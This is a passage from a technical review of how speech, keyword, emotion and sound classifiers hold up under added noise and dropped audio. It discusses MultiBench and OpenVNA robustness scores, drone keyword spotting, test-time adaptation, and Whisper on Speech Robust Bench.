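The white noise test doesn't scale the noise to the speech, so it is far harder on quiet recordings. With speech at an RMS of 0.05, a p of 0.1 puts the noise 6 dB above the speech. At about that level, the Aurora-2 recogniser missed 70% of the digits even after training on noisy speech. For speech this quiet, nine-tenths of the scale from 0 to 1 would be even noisier, and the mild static of a working microphone would take up only a small part near 0.

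The definition of structured drop fits more than one procedure, partly because the appendix gives no value for m, the length of a dropped run. If every time step can start a run with probability p, the share of the recording lost is about 1 − (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.1 and runs of ten steps, that is 65%, compared with 10% for random drop. If the software instead picks one starting point per clip and drops one run there with probability p, then with p = 0.1 again, 90% of clips lose nothing.

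### Waveforms or features

Although the appendix discusses waveforms, the models in MultiBench do not take them as input. For the datasets of people talking, a program called COVAREP first takes 100 measurements a second, each made up of 74 numbers describing properties of the voice, such as its pitch and whether the vocal cords are vibrating. For Kinetics, a collection of video clips of human actions, the audio input is a log-mel spectrogram with 763 time frames and 40 bands.

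MultiBench most likely damages these features, not the sound itself. *OpenVNA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later toolkit for the same kind of test, describes MultiBench as limited to feature-level imperfections. It also cites MultiBench when describing random and structured drop as overwriting feature vectors with zeros. On that account, the sequence keeps its length. MultiBench's documentation mentions robustness tests on raw data, but its example is misspelt text.

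Adding noise to extracted features instead of the waveform changes what the tests measure. Static in a waveform raises the faint cells of a log-mel spectrogram and hardly changes the loud ones. Gaussian noise added directly to the spectrogram changes every cell by the same typical amount and lowers a cell as often as it raises it, which microphone noise does not do. Unless the software rescales the COVAREP measurements first, the effect on them would also depend on their units. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is negligible for a pitch of 200 Hz but severely distorts a value that is 1 when the vocal cords vibrate and 0 when they don't.

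The length of a dropped time step also varies. At 100 measurements a second, one step is 10 ms, or 160 samples at 16 kHz. For some models, the software also averages the features over each spoken word to align them with the transcript, so one step is a whole word. Random drop with p = 0.1 could therefore remove 1,600 scattered samples from each second of raw audio, ten 10 ms steps a second, or one word in ten.

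A zero does not always represent silence. In an ordinary log-mel spectrogram, silence is a large negative number. If the software has shifted the features to have a mean of zero, as in SpecAugment, a zero is the average value and may barely affect the model. The closest earlier parallel is probably the phone systems of the 2000s, which sent feature vectors over a network and lost some on the way.

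### Relative and effective robustness

Liang and colleagues plot each model's accuracy against the noise level and reduce the curve to two numbers. Both are relative to a baseline, late fusion (LF), which gives each type of input its own network, joins the networks' outputs end to end and classifies the result. The researchers chose LF because it is the most basic method that ran on every dataset.

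Relative robustness is the area between the model's curve and the baseline's:

τ(f) = ∫ [acc_σ(f) − acc_σ(LF)] dσ

Here f is the model, σ is the noise level (from 0 to 1), and acc_σ is the accuracy at that level. A positive value means the model was more accurate than the baseline on average over all levels.

Effective robustness removes the head start that a model has on clean data:

ρ(f) = ∫ [acc_σ(f) − β_LF(acc₀(f))] dσ

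β_LF(acc₀(f)) is the baseline's accuracy at level σ, with its whole curve shifted up or down to start at the model's clean accuracy. A positive score means the model lost less accuracy than the baseline.

Suppose a test has three noise levels:

| Noise level | Baseline | Model | Model minus baseline | Shifted baseline | Model minus shifted baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
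| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 | 0.80 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.70 | −0.12 |

The trapezoidal rule approximates an integral by averaging each pair of neighbouring differences, multiplying each average by the distance between the levels (0.5) and adding the results. Relative robustness is 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.01 = +0.04. Effective robustness is 0.5 × (−0.03) + 0.5 × (−0.09) = −0.06. The model is more accurate than the baseline over most of the range, but it loses 32 percentage points between no noise and full noise, while the baseline loses 20.

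Effective robustness equals relative robustness minus the model's lead on clean data, because shifting the baseline subtracts the same amount at every level. In the example, that is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06.

MultiBench found two slight trends across its datasets. Models with higher clean accuracy tended to stay ahead under noise, and so had higher relative robustness, but they also tended to have lower effective robustness. Several of the strongest methods lost accuracy faster than the baseline, including the Multimodal Transformer, which was the most accurate on all four datasets of people talking. Very few methods did well on both measures.

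The lower effective robustness of accurate models is weak evidence that they are fragile, because it partly follows from how the measure is defined. Enough noise reduces every model to guessing, so a good model eventually loses its lead over a poor one. For example, two classifiers that choose between two equally common answers might score 80% and 70% on clean data. If both decline steadily to 50% at full noise, the better one is more accurate at every level before the last, yet its effective robustness relative to the other is −0.05. It could avoid a negative score only if its lead grew beyond the initial 10 points at some noise level.

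The measure comes from Taori and colleagues, who studied image classifiers. They plotted many models' accuracy on the altered test set against their accuracy on the original one, fitted a trend, and checked whether a model lay above it. Unlike a shifted baseline, a fitted trend can allow for a lead that shrinks under noise.

### What the tests found for audio

MultiBench gives no overall robustness figure for audio alone. Its summary rescales each dataset's results to a range of 0 to 1 and then averages across datasets, eight of which contain no audio. The slight trends above therefore reflect results on data such as hospital records, robot arm movements and share prices as much as results on voices.

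The separate results for the four datasets of people talking say more. Each asks for a choice between two answers, and on clean data the accuracies were:

| Dataset | Question | Sound only | Transcript only | Best combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MUStARD | Is the speaker being sarcastic? | 64.9% | 68.6% | 71.8% |
| CMU-MOSI | Is the opinion positive or negative? | 65.5% | 74.2% | 83.0% |
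| UR-FUNNY | Is this a punchline? | 57.2% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| CMU-MOSEI | Is the opinion positive or negative? | 66.4% | 78.8% | 82.1% |

Performance fell very quickly towards chance as the noise rose. Models that used only sound were the least robust to damaged sound, and models that also used the transcript and the picture were slightly more robust. Liang and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no table of accuracies under noise. Their protocol makes one series of damaged test sets for each type of input, so the results do not separate static from dropped time steps.

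The sound-only models were not much better than chance even on clean audio. On UR-FUNNY, where half the clips are punchlines, the model beat chance by only seven points. The combined models could also use a transcript, which the audio tests left intact. A model can appear robust to bad audio because it hardly uses the audio. MCTN is the extreme case. It trains on several types of input but needs only the transcript afterwards, so its accuracy stayed constant however badly the sound was damaged. On clean data it was 3 to 9 points less accurate than the best combination, and on sarcasm it did slightly worse than the sound-only model.

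A transcript unaffected by the noise is also unrealistic in most applications, where software makes the transcript from the same recording. Static that spoils the voice measurements would put wrong words in the transcript too.

### Digits with the noise already in them

One MultiBench dataset, AV-MNIST, does contain background noise. It pairs pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of people saying the same digits, and the model has to name the digit. The task is easy with either the picture or the recording alone, so the dataset's creators degraded both. They removed 75% of the energy from each picture with principal component analysis, a method that rebuilds a picture from its main patterns of variation, and added noise from ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds, to the speech. Liang and colleagues write that this use of real noise inspired further robustness tests in MultiBench,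 which makes it more surprising that none of them tests background noise.

There are 55,000 pairs of pictures and spoken digits for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The spoken digits came from a smaller collection, so the makers reused recordings with different noise until every picture had one. The software then converts each recording into a spectrogram of 112 by 112 cells.

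A model that used only the sound got 42.0% of the digits right, against 10% for guessing. A model that used only the pictures got 65.1%, late fusion of the two got 71.7%, and the best method, which searches automatically for a good way to connect the two networks, got 72.8%. Adding the badly damaged speech to the pictures raised accuracy by about seven points.

These figures come from models trained and tested on noisy recordings, so the models learn to recognise digits through the noise, as in multi-condition training. The three audio tests instead use models trained only on clean data and damage only the test recordings. MultiBench also reports no result for the same digits without noise, so the 42.0% doesn't show how much the noise hurt performance.

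The dataset's description doesn't give the SNR. There was no official code for making the dataset, and researchers' scripts add the noise in different ways, so Liang and colleagues warn against comparing results from different versions. Because the data is split into training and test sets by picture, the same recording of a person saying *seven* might appear in both with different noise.

### What OpenVNA changed

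By 2024, researchers working on the same kinds of task were still each choosing their own artificial noise, which made their results hard to compare. Yuan and colleagues built OpenVNA to give them a shared set of noises. It covers judging a speaker's opinion and judging a speaker's intention, and includes eight models designed to withstand noise. Users can upload a video to a web page, damage it and see whether the model's prediction changes.

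The main change for audio is that OpenVNA adds noise to the sound before the software extracts any features. The static can be white, pink, brown, blue, violet or velvet noise. OpenVNA also has recordings of real noise from nine settings, such as parks and restaurants, which provide the background noise test that MultiBench lacked. Other options add echo or muffle the sound as a wall would.

OpenVNA also accounts for the errors that a speech recogniser makes on noisy audio, so noise in the sound can corrupt the transcript as well.

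The level runs from 0 to 1 for random drop, structured drop and park noise, but only from 0 to 0.10 for white noise, which avoids spending most of the test on recordings too noisy to be useful. The noise levels are amplitudes, not SNRs, so the same setting is harder on a quiet clip than on a loud one.

For scoring, OpenVNA drops the baseline and uses the area under the accuracy curve:

γ(f) = ∫ acc_σ(f) dσ

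The integral runs from the lowest to the highest level of that fault, and the software approximates it from ten points. The published values must be averages over this range, because they are percentages such as 63% and the range for white noise is only 0.10 wide. An average is easy to read but hides the shape of the curve, so a model that falls steadily from 80% to 60% scores the same as one that stays at 70%.

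Yuan and colleagues report 13 results for each fault, from eight models with extra training on damaged data and five of the same models without it. The lowest and highest average accuracies were:

| Fault | CH-SIMS v2 (Chinese) | CMU-MOSI (English) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White noise in the sound | 59.1–63.4% | 62.2–66.5% |
| Park noise in the sound | 59.3–63.8% | 63.1–67.6% |
| Random drop of feature vectors | 62.4–67.9% | 63.0–68.7% |
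| Structured drop of feature vectors | 63.5–68.9% | 63.9–71.0% |
| Blurred picture | 76.1–77.6% | 76.5–84.2% |

Audio noise did far more harm than image blur, by 13 points or more on the Chinese clips. Part of the gap may come from the choice of ranges, since no amount of blur is equivalent to a noise amplitude of 0.10. But the damaged transcripts probably explain much of it, because MultiBench had found that the transcript was usually the most informative input. White noise and park noise had almost the same effect, so a developer choosing among these models would have learned little more from the second test.

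OpenVNA left only the drop tests unchanged. It still replaces feature vectors with zeros instead of removing samples from the waveform. The models receive text, sound and picture as sequences of feature vectors, and the results do not isolate the sound, so they do not show how a model handles gaps in a recording.

The extra training gave mixed results. On the Chinese clips, the models trained on randomly dropped features did better under white noise in all five comparisons, by 1.5 points on average, although they had not trained on white noise. On CMU-MOSI, the models trained on the same type of damage used in the test, which should help more, but under white noise three of the five improved and two got worse. The results have no error ranges, and differences of a point or two could be chance.

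## Sound, keyword and emotion classifiers under noise

When half a second of audio is missing, a speech recogniser usually loses only the words in the gap. A classifier gives the whole clip one label, which can still be right if half a second is missing from ten seconds of barking, but an error makes the result for the whole clip wrong. A classifier can also mistake added noise for one of the sounds it has a label for. Tests assume that corrupting a recording leaves the correct label unchanged, but adding noise to everyday sounds can change it. AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips with 527 labels, has labels for rain, crowds, static and white noise. If a tester mixes rain into a recording of a dog, "rain" correctly describes the result, though the test may score it as an error.

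### Keywords over a drone's rotors

A keyword spotter is a small network that runs continuously and detects when someone says one of a short list of words. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Normalise or condition?*, built one for spoken commands to a drone, with the microphone on the drone. The network chose among ten commands and two other labels, one for other words and one for rotor noise without speech. The researchers mixed one-second clips from Google Speech Commands, a public collection of single words, with noise recorded on a drone. The test noise always came from a drone that was not in the training data. They measured speech power only where someone was speaking, so pauses did not distort the SNR.

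| Training noise | Clean words | Words at 0 dB | Words at −15 dB | Noise-only clips labelled as words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.0% | 61.2% | 15.8% | 100% |
| General background noise | 96.0% | 82.6% | 29.9% | 43.1% |
| Another drone's rotors | 96.7% | 89.6% | 42.8% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most on a drone, where a false alarm causes an unwanted manoeuvre. A test that used only spoken commands would have missed these false alarms.

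Lin and colleagues then measured the noise in each frequency band over the two seconds before each clip. One version of their system subtracted this noise level from the spectrogram, much as Boll had done in 1979. Another kept the spectrogram unchanged and gave the network the noise level as a second input. On single clips, both versions did about two points better on average than the plain spectrogram. On 4.4 hours of continuous rotor noise, at the same threshold, the subtracting version raised 7.7 false alarms an hour, compared with 0.8 for the plain spectrogram and 1.0 for the version with the second input. Subtraction removes the absolute sound level, and that level helps to distinguish noise alone from a faint word. With thresholds set to allow one false alarm an hour, the subtracting version detected 75.3% of commands at 0 dB, compared with 84.2% for the plain spectrogram.

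Other sounds caused far more trouble than rotors. In recordings where a loudspeaker played alarms, footsteps and traffic near a running drone, every version raised roughly 25 to 50 false alarms an hour. Nearby speech triggered more than 100 detections an hour, although some of it contained command words. When Lin and colleagues added everyday sounds and overlapping words to the training clips, the plain version's detections fell from 27 to 15 an hour on the sounds and from 143 to 66 on the speech.

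### White noise and recorded noise at the same strength

SNR alone is a poor guide to how much a noise will reduce accuracy. In *AdaKWS*, Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a similar small network on the 35 words of Speech Commands. At −10 dB it got 61% of the words right over an air conditioner, 32% over typing, 26% over babble and 21% over a copy machine. They set white noise by a fixed level instead of an SNR, and accuracy fell from 71% to 41% as the level rose from 0.01 to 0.03. A fixed level can mean very different SNRs for loud and quiet clips, so the white-noise results can't be compared directly with the others.

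Chernyak, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *PatchDSU*, did use the same SNRs for white noise and for music from the MUSAN collection. They trained a keyword spotter separately on each of three sources of words, without using the test noises in training, and scored it with F1, which combines missed and false detections into one number out of 100. At 5 dB the ordinary network scored:

| Source of the words | Clean | White noise | Music |
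| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech Commands | 98.1 | 93.5 | 90.5 |
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 94.6 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| TED talks | 74.6 | 49.4 | 55.9 |

White noise was the milder of the two noises on Speech Commands but the harsher on the other sources, probably because of differences in training. Speech Commands comes with background recordings, including artificial white and pink noise, and Chernyak and colleagues added these to the training clips. The other two sources have no such recordings, so those networks had little protection against a noise that covers the high-frequency consonants. A developer can't tell whether white noise will be the easier or harder test without knowing what the model trained on.

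*Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (2025) compares keyword spotters under white noise and pub noise. One that used an encoder pre-trained with added noise did best at every SNR in both types of noise. It beat versions built on Whisper's encoder, even though Whisper had trained on much more speech.

In *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detectors*, Li, Chen and Wei (2025) added white noise and recorded background noise to audio and tested how well ten detectors could tell whether a voice was synthetic. All ten were nearly perfect on clean audio. Most stayed reliable under both kinds of noise as long as a standard estimate of sound quality remained acceptable, but overall detection got much worse at 5 dB. Detectors built on large pre-trained speech models generally did best, and one based on Wave2Vec2BERT held up relatively well even at 5 dB.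 Two older designs that lost a lot of accuracy in noise also depended heavily on high frequencies, where speech is weakest and even moderate white noise can cover it.

### Emotions that turn into other emotions

Average accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on a single label. Tran and colleagues scaled white noise to each clip's level and broke down their emotion results by label. At the strongest noise, about 12 dB, the ordinary network's accuracy on neutral speech fell from 99.9% to 28.5%, and one quantum-style network's accuracy fell to 5.5%. Both networks mostly labelled the neutral clips as sad. Tran and colleagues suggest that noise overlaps the flat spectrum of neutral speech, and that neutral and sad speech already resemble each other.

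Yet the ordinary network's overall accuracy stayed above 85% at every noise level. Neutral is one of seven equally common emotions, so losing 71 points on it lowers the average by only about ten. A system that used such a network to track patients' moods could report more sadness whenever the microphone got noisier. The recordings come from only two speakers, though, so the same confusion may not appear with other voices.

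Emotion models that give a rating instead of a label need a different check. In audEERING's *Robustness background noise*, a set of tests by a company that makes such models, a rating counts as unchanged if it moves by less than 0.05 when noise is added to the clip. The tests also measure how far noise lowers the model's agreement with human ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over two collections of emotional speech, the results for one model were:

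| Added sound | Ratings unchanged | Change in agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coughing | 53% | −0.06 |
| White noise | 57% | −0.03 |
| Sneezing | 61% | −0.03 |
| Babble | 70% | −0.03 |
| Environmental noise | 78% | −0.02 |
| Music | 79% | −0.02 |

audEERING wanted at least 90% of ratings unchanged, and the model missed that target for every sound on both collections. It also wanted agreement to fall by no more than 0.05, and ten of those twelve tests passed. So noise moved many individual ratings while barely affecting the model's average performance. A researcher comparing thousands of calls might not mind, but someone judging a single call should. White noise moved more ratings than babble or music did, but the results list no SNRs, so it may simply have been louder.

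Choosing the noise is difficult in tests of speech emotion recognition. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) describes a test of models trained on clean audio, which uses podcast speech mixed with recorded city scenes, always at 0 dB. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) warns that a different set of noises can lead to a different conclusion about robustness. It separates noises that change the emotion people perceive from noises that don't. Background laughter, for example, might make a flat sentence sound cheerful to anyone, so a changed prediction isn't necessarily an error.

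### When the recorder changes

Most of these tests add sounds to existing recordings rather than testing the recorder. Tasks in DCASE, a series of challenges in classifying everyday sounds, come closest to testing the recorder. One task is to identify the type of place where a recording was made, such as a park or a metro station. The classifier has to identify the background itself, so it can't be removed as noise.

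The 2020 version has 64 hours of audio in ten types of place, from several recorders. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) sets up a strict test on this data: a classifier trains on labelled recordings from one device, A, and then faces recordings from two other real devices and three simulated ones. To simulate a device, software convolves device A's audio with the impulse response of a real device, which is its output for a single sharp click. This multiplies the power at each frequency by a fixed factor. In a log-mel spectrogram, multiplication becomes addition:

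S′(i, m) ≈ S(i, m) + c(i)

Here S(i, m) is the cell for band i in window m, and c(i) depends on the device and the band but not on time. A microphone that halves the power above 4 kHz lowers every cell in those bands by 3 dB, whereas static raises only the faint cells.

Subtracting each band's average over the clip would remove c(i) completely. It would also remove any steady hum that distinguishes one place from another, much as subtraction on the drone removed the evidence that nobody was speaking. One alternative is to vary c(i) during training, as Freq-MixStyle does. It blends the mean and spread of each band in one clip with those of another, so the network trains on clips that sound as if they came from many slightly different microphones. Domain adaptation, the method in the 2026 study, instead uses unlabelled recordings from the other devices. A second network is trained to identify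 the device from the classifier's internal values, and the classifier is trained to prevent this.

Training that imitates different recording devices doesn't always help under noise. Chernyak and colleagues wrote their own version of Freq-MixStyle for keyword recognition. On Speech Commands, it raised the F1 score at 20 dB of white noise from 96.2 to 97.3, but under music at the same SNR it lowered the score from 95.9 to 87.8. A related method, DSU, draws the new means and spreads at random around the observed ones. It did better at −5 dB, raising the score from 88.5 to 91.2 under white noise and from 82.6 to 86.6 under music. Chernyak and colleagues did not test either method on a change of recorder.

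The DCASE organisers have since made one part of the problem easier by identifying the device used for each test recording, according to *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (2025). Teams can now build specialised models for devices in the training data, though some test devices are still new. Providing the device identity is realistic, since a phone app can usually look up the model of the phone.

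When Lin and colleagues made the test audio up to 20 dB louder or quieter, networks that used a plain spectrogram lost up to 6.6 points of accuracy at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB. The accuracy of a network a sixth of the size fell from 86.3% to 59.2%. Networks whose input measured each frequency band relative to the noise level were unaffected.

### How far a recording moves inside a model

Many sound classifiers have two parts. A large pre-trained network turns the clip into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a small classifier picks a label from the embedding. Srivastava, Wu and colleagues, in *A Study on Robustness to Perturbations for Representations of Environmental Sound* (2022), measured how far embeddings move when the recording changes. They altered city sounds in four ways that imitate cheap or distant microphones: cutting low frequencies, cutting high frequencies,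 changing the gain and adding echo. They used three measures:

- Cosine distance compares the direction of each clip's embedding before and after the change.
- Cophenetic correlation distance groups similar clips into a tree and checks whether the tree changes.
- Fréchet audio distance compares the mean and spread of the whole collection before and after. For a single number it is (μ − μ′)² + (σ − σ′)², where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

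If every embedding moves by 2 in the same direction, the Fréchet distance is 4, but the tree doesn't change. The clips still form the same groups, but a classifier trained on clean recordings now has its boundaries in the wrong place. This may be why the Fréchet distance followed the loss of accuracy most closely of the three measures.

Srivastava and colleagues found that filtering moved the embeddings more than gain or echo did. Of the two pre-trained networks, YAMNet's embeddings shifted more on the cosine and tree measures. OpenL3 lost accuracy faster, but even at its worst it was more accurate than YAMNet. These distances can be computed without labels, so a developer could use them to compare microphones before annotating any recordings. The study did not add noise or drop samples, so its results provide little evidence about static or gaps.

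### Four kinds of artificial static

Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025), in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, provide recipes for several kinds of static, as part of a test for models that classify video clips by sound and picture. Each recipe starts with raw noise n:

| Noise | How the software makes n | Where the noise falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Draws a number from N(0, 1) for every sample | Evenly over the clip |
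| Impulse | Puts extreme positive or negative values at random samples | In isolated clicks |
| Shot | Draws from a Poisson distribution based on the waveform, then centres the result on zero | Depends on the waveform |
| Speckle | Multiplies every sample by a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero | Where the sound is loud |

Unlike MultiBench, the software then scales the noise to a chosen SNR for each clip before adding it. The five severity levels are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB.

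Speckle is close to random drop because in both cases the error is the signal multiplied by independent random factors with a mean of zero, though for random drop those factors take only two values. By the earlier formula, speckle at 20 dB matches a loss of about 1% of samples, at 10 dB about 9% and at 0 dB half. A result for speckle in the sound alone would therefore be good indirect evidence about random drop.

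Maharana and colleagues report only average results for damaged sound with an intact picture, taken over 15 corruptions that include static and recorded rain, sirens and crowds. At the highest severity, the accuracy of the CAV-MAE model fell from 65.5% to 50.5% on VGGSound (309 labels) and from 88.1% to 81.0% on Kinetics-Sounds (32 labels). Sound carries more of the relevant information in VGGSound than in Kinetics-Sounds. The intact picture presumably reduced both losses. Because the averages combine static with recorded noise, it's unclear from them which did more harm.

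### Missing audio

None of these studies drops individual samples, but a few remove longer stretches. The "interference" corruption in the test by Maharana and colleagues silences between 10% and 50% of the sound at random times. It also rotates the video frames, and they give no separate result for the silence. At the highest level, with half the sound gone, CAV-MAE scored 54.9% on VGGSound and 79.4% on Kinetics-Sounds. Its VGGSound score fell by about 11 points, rotation included, compared with an average of 15 points for corruptions of sound alone. That fits the idea that a classifier can still give a ten-second clip the right label when the sound has large gaps.

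Missing audio does more harm in short clips. Tran and colleagues shifted each emotional utterance or sustained vowel forwards or backwards, typically by up to 15% of its length, cut off whatever ran past the end and filled the other end with zeros. This lowered accuracy by 20% to 50%, more than any of their other corruptions, including white noise. Both networks tended to label the cut emotional clips as fear. The drop in accuracy can't be attributed entirely to the missing sound, because the shift also moved the remaining speech to a different position in the spectrogram.

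Mohamed and Schuller (2020), in *I have vxxx bxx connexxxn!*, tested loss more directly by removing frames from speech before emotion recognition. They simulated the losses with a Markov chain with two main parameters, from the same family as the Gilbert model for lost packets. Training on speech with simulated losses made the models more robust to later losses. Mohamed and Schuller (2020), in *ConcealNet*, instead trained a network to fill the gaps. This considerably improved both the reconstructed audio and the emotion ratings when losses were frequent but short, but did not bring the same benefit when losses were long, as was also found with speech recognisers.

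### Adapting to noise after training

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the recordings it receives in use, without needing correct labels for them. The simplest version changes batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts a mean from each internal value and divides by a standard deviation, both calculated from the training data. Noise shifts the internal values, so the software recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the noisy clips.

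Xiao and colleagues found that this alone raised their keyword spotter's accuracy from 41.3% to 67.4% under the strongest white noise. Their full method, AdaKWS, reached 69.9%. It also adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, but only on clips where they are already fairly confident and where masking part of the input affects them in a consistent way. On a mixture of recorded everyday noises the gains were smaller:

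| SNR | Without adaptation | Recomputed statistics | AdaKWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 dB | 74.8% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| 0 dB | 63.0% | 69.3% | 70.1% |
| −10 dB | 45.7% | 54.6% | 55.0% |

The method needs many clips at once. In household noise at −10 dB, accuracy was 45.1% without adaptation, 50.6% with groups of 32 clips and 57.0% with groups of 128. A smart speaker would take a while to collect 128 spoken keywords, and the background noise may have changed by then.

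Adaptation helps most when a network was not trained on the kind of noise in the test. Lin and colleagues recomputed the statistics of their drone networks on unlabelled audio from the test drone. The network trained on general background noise gained 3.3 points, but the networks trained on another drone's rotors lost 0.4 to 1.1 points.

Adapting a model during testing can also sharply reduce its accuracy. Tent, an earlier method, pushes a model towards confident predictions on every clip, including those it has misclassified. When Maharana and colleagues applied Tent to CAV-MAE with damaged sound and an intact picture, accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.9% on VGGSound but rose by half a point on Kinetics-Sounds, which has far fewer labels to confuse. Their own method, which gives uncertain clips less weight or leaves them out, raised accuracy on VGGSound to 54.8%, still more than ten points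 below the accuracy on clean sound.

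## Large recognisers under controlled noise, 2022 to 2026

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to noise that its training data lacked. A developer can also train on so much varied audio that few noises are new to the model. OpenAI did this with Whisper, training it on 680,000 hours of audio and matching text from the internet, compared with 5,000 hours in the noise experiment with Deep Speech. Between 2022 and 2026, several groups tested Whisper and competing models on speech with noise added at set strengths.

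### Whisper in white noise and pub noise

Whisper takes in up to 30 seconds of audio at a time as a log-mel spectrogram. Its encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors. Its decoder then writes the transcript piece by piece, using those vectors and the text it has written so far.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, mixed no noise into Whisper's training speech. They relied on the noise already present in internet recordings, which come from many kinds of places, microphones and speakers. A later version of the largest model, large-v2, was trained for longer and with SpecAugment masking.

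"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" tested Whisper on LibriSpeech recordings with added white noise or pub noise from the Audio Degradation Toolbox, setting the noise level relative to the power of each clip. It compared Whisper with 14 other models on the same audio. Twelve had been pre-trained or fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and the other two were NVIDIA models trained on a mixture of datasets that included it.

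At 40 dB, where the noise is barely audible, many of the 14 other models made fewer errors than Whisper, as one would expect of models trained mainly on recordings from the same collection as the test recordings. Their errors rose faster than Whisper's as the noise got louder, and below 10 dB in pub noise Whisper made fewer errors than all of them. NVIDIA's models were the best at low noise. The next best, a model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech alone, lost accuracy even faster than NVIDIA's. The crossing point is approximate because Radford and colleagues give the results as curves without a table. They describe Whisper's advantage as clearest in pub noise.

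A model trained only on LibriSpeech's audiobook readings is much like the Aurora-2 recogniser trained on clean digits. Whisper had high effective robustness, in MultiBench's terms, because it performed worse than such models at low noise but better at high noise.

The gap was wider on recordings without artificial degradation. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper large-v2 with a version of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that first learns from audio without transcripts. Both got 2.7% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech. On 13 other test sets, the average error rate was 12.8% for Whisper and 29.3% for wav2vec 2.0. On the CHiME-6 dinner-party recordings, the rates were 25.5% and 65.8%. These sets also differ from LibriSpeech in accent, vocabulary and speaking style, so noise accounts for only part of the difference.

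*Whisper-AT* (2023) reports that Whisper's internal representation changes with the noise and holds rich information about background sounds. Whisper may therefore cope with noise partly by identifying it, rather than only by removing it early on. One of the drone keyword spotters also used information about the noise, receiving its level as a second input.

### Speech Robust Bench

Whisper's test used two noises and one collection of speech. Other developers tested their models on other noises, which made the results hard to compare. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Robust Bench*, built a common test with 114 scenarios. These include echo, accents, special effects and attacks designed to fool a model. For static and background noise, the procedure is:

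1. Take clean recordings from LibriSpeech, TED talks and, for Spanish, audiobooks.
2. For white noise, scale the noise to the chosen SNR and add it.
3. For background noise, pick a random recording from one of four collections. Cut it if it is longer than the speech and repeat it if it is shorter, then scale it to the chosen SNR and add it.
4. Transcribe the clean and damaged versions with the same model and compare the error rates.

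The four collections are ESC-50, MUSAN, Microsoft's MS-SNSD and WHAM!, which contains noise from places such as cafés and bars. Each is used to make a separate noisy copy of the test set, and MUSAN also supplies music and other people's speech for two further tests. The collections vary widely in size. ESC-50 has 2,000 clips of about five seconds, while the average LibriSpeech test clip lasts 7.4 seconds, so the noise often has to be looped. The test uses only 51 MS-SNSD recordings for 2,620 LibriSpeech clips, so each recording is used about 50 times at every noise level.

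It is unclear how loud the noise was. The main text gives SNRs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB for background noise, but a table in the appendix gives 0, 10, 20 and 30 dB for both background and white noise. The difference matters because a recogniser that copes at 10 dB can still fail at 0 dB, where the noise is as loud as the speech. The table has at least one error (a low-pass filter at "2833 kHz", which must mean hertz), so it may be less reliable than the main text.

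None of the listed corruptions drops samples. The closest is tremolo, an effect that raises and lowers the volume 20 times a second, down to silence at its strongest setting. Shah and colleagues average its results with those of other special effects.

The benchmark includes the CHiME-6 parties, whose recorders dropped samples, but distance, overlapping voices and kitchen noise also degrade the recordings. Whisper large-v2 got about 25.5% of the words wrong with the close microphones and 52.5% with the distant ones. The first figure matches the one Radford and colleagues reported, so they probably used the close microphones too.

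### Weighting errors by sound quality

Shah and colleagues start from the rise in the word error rate, which they call WER degradation:

D = WER(damaged) − WER(clean)

Subtracting the clean error removes much of the distortion caused by spelling. On TED talks, Shah and colleagues measured a clean error of 12.0% for Whisper large-v2, while Radford and colleagues reported 4.0%. Radford and colleagues had standardised the spelling of numbers, contractions and the like before counting errors, whereas Shah and colleagues only removed punctuation and capitals. Without standardised spelling, "20" counts as wrong where the reference has "twenty", with or without noise, so the error mostly cancels in D.

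Before averaging over scenarios, they divide D by an estimate of how bad the audio sounds. Two programs supply it. PESQ compares the damaged clip with the clean original, and DNSMOS is a neural network that predicts the score a listener would give. Shah and colleagues rescale the results to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, with higher numbers for worse sound. Clean speech gets 23, and the noises get:

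| Noise | Mildest level | Second | Third | Harshest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White noise | 53 | 77 | 92 | 83 |
| MS-SNSD | 51 | 62 | 77 | 90 |
| WHAM! | 23 | 46 | 74 | 93 |
| MUSAN | 25 | 43 | 63 | 76 |
| ESC-50 | 27 | 42 | 58 | 74 |

At the mildest level, white noise rates about twice as bad as MUSAN noise, so the same rise in errors counts for about half as much under white noise. (The 83 for the harshest white noise is odd, because louder hiss should not sound better. The 2024 version of the paper has 101.)

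The idea of adjusting errors for difficulty comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich, who divided each image classifier's errors by AlexNet's so that hard corruptions would not dominate the average. A quality rating instead estimates how unpleasant a recording sounds, and a hiss can be unpleasant without hiding any words.

The weighted scores for English, averaged over all noise levels, are below. Lower is better.

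| Model | Clean error | White noise | Background noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
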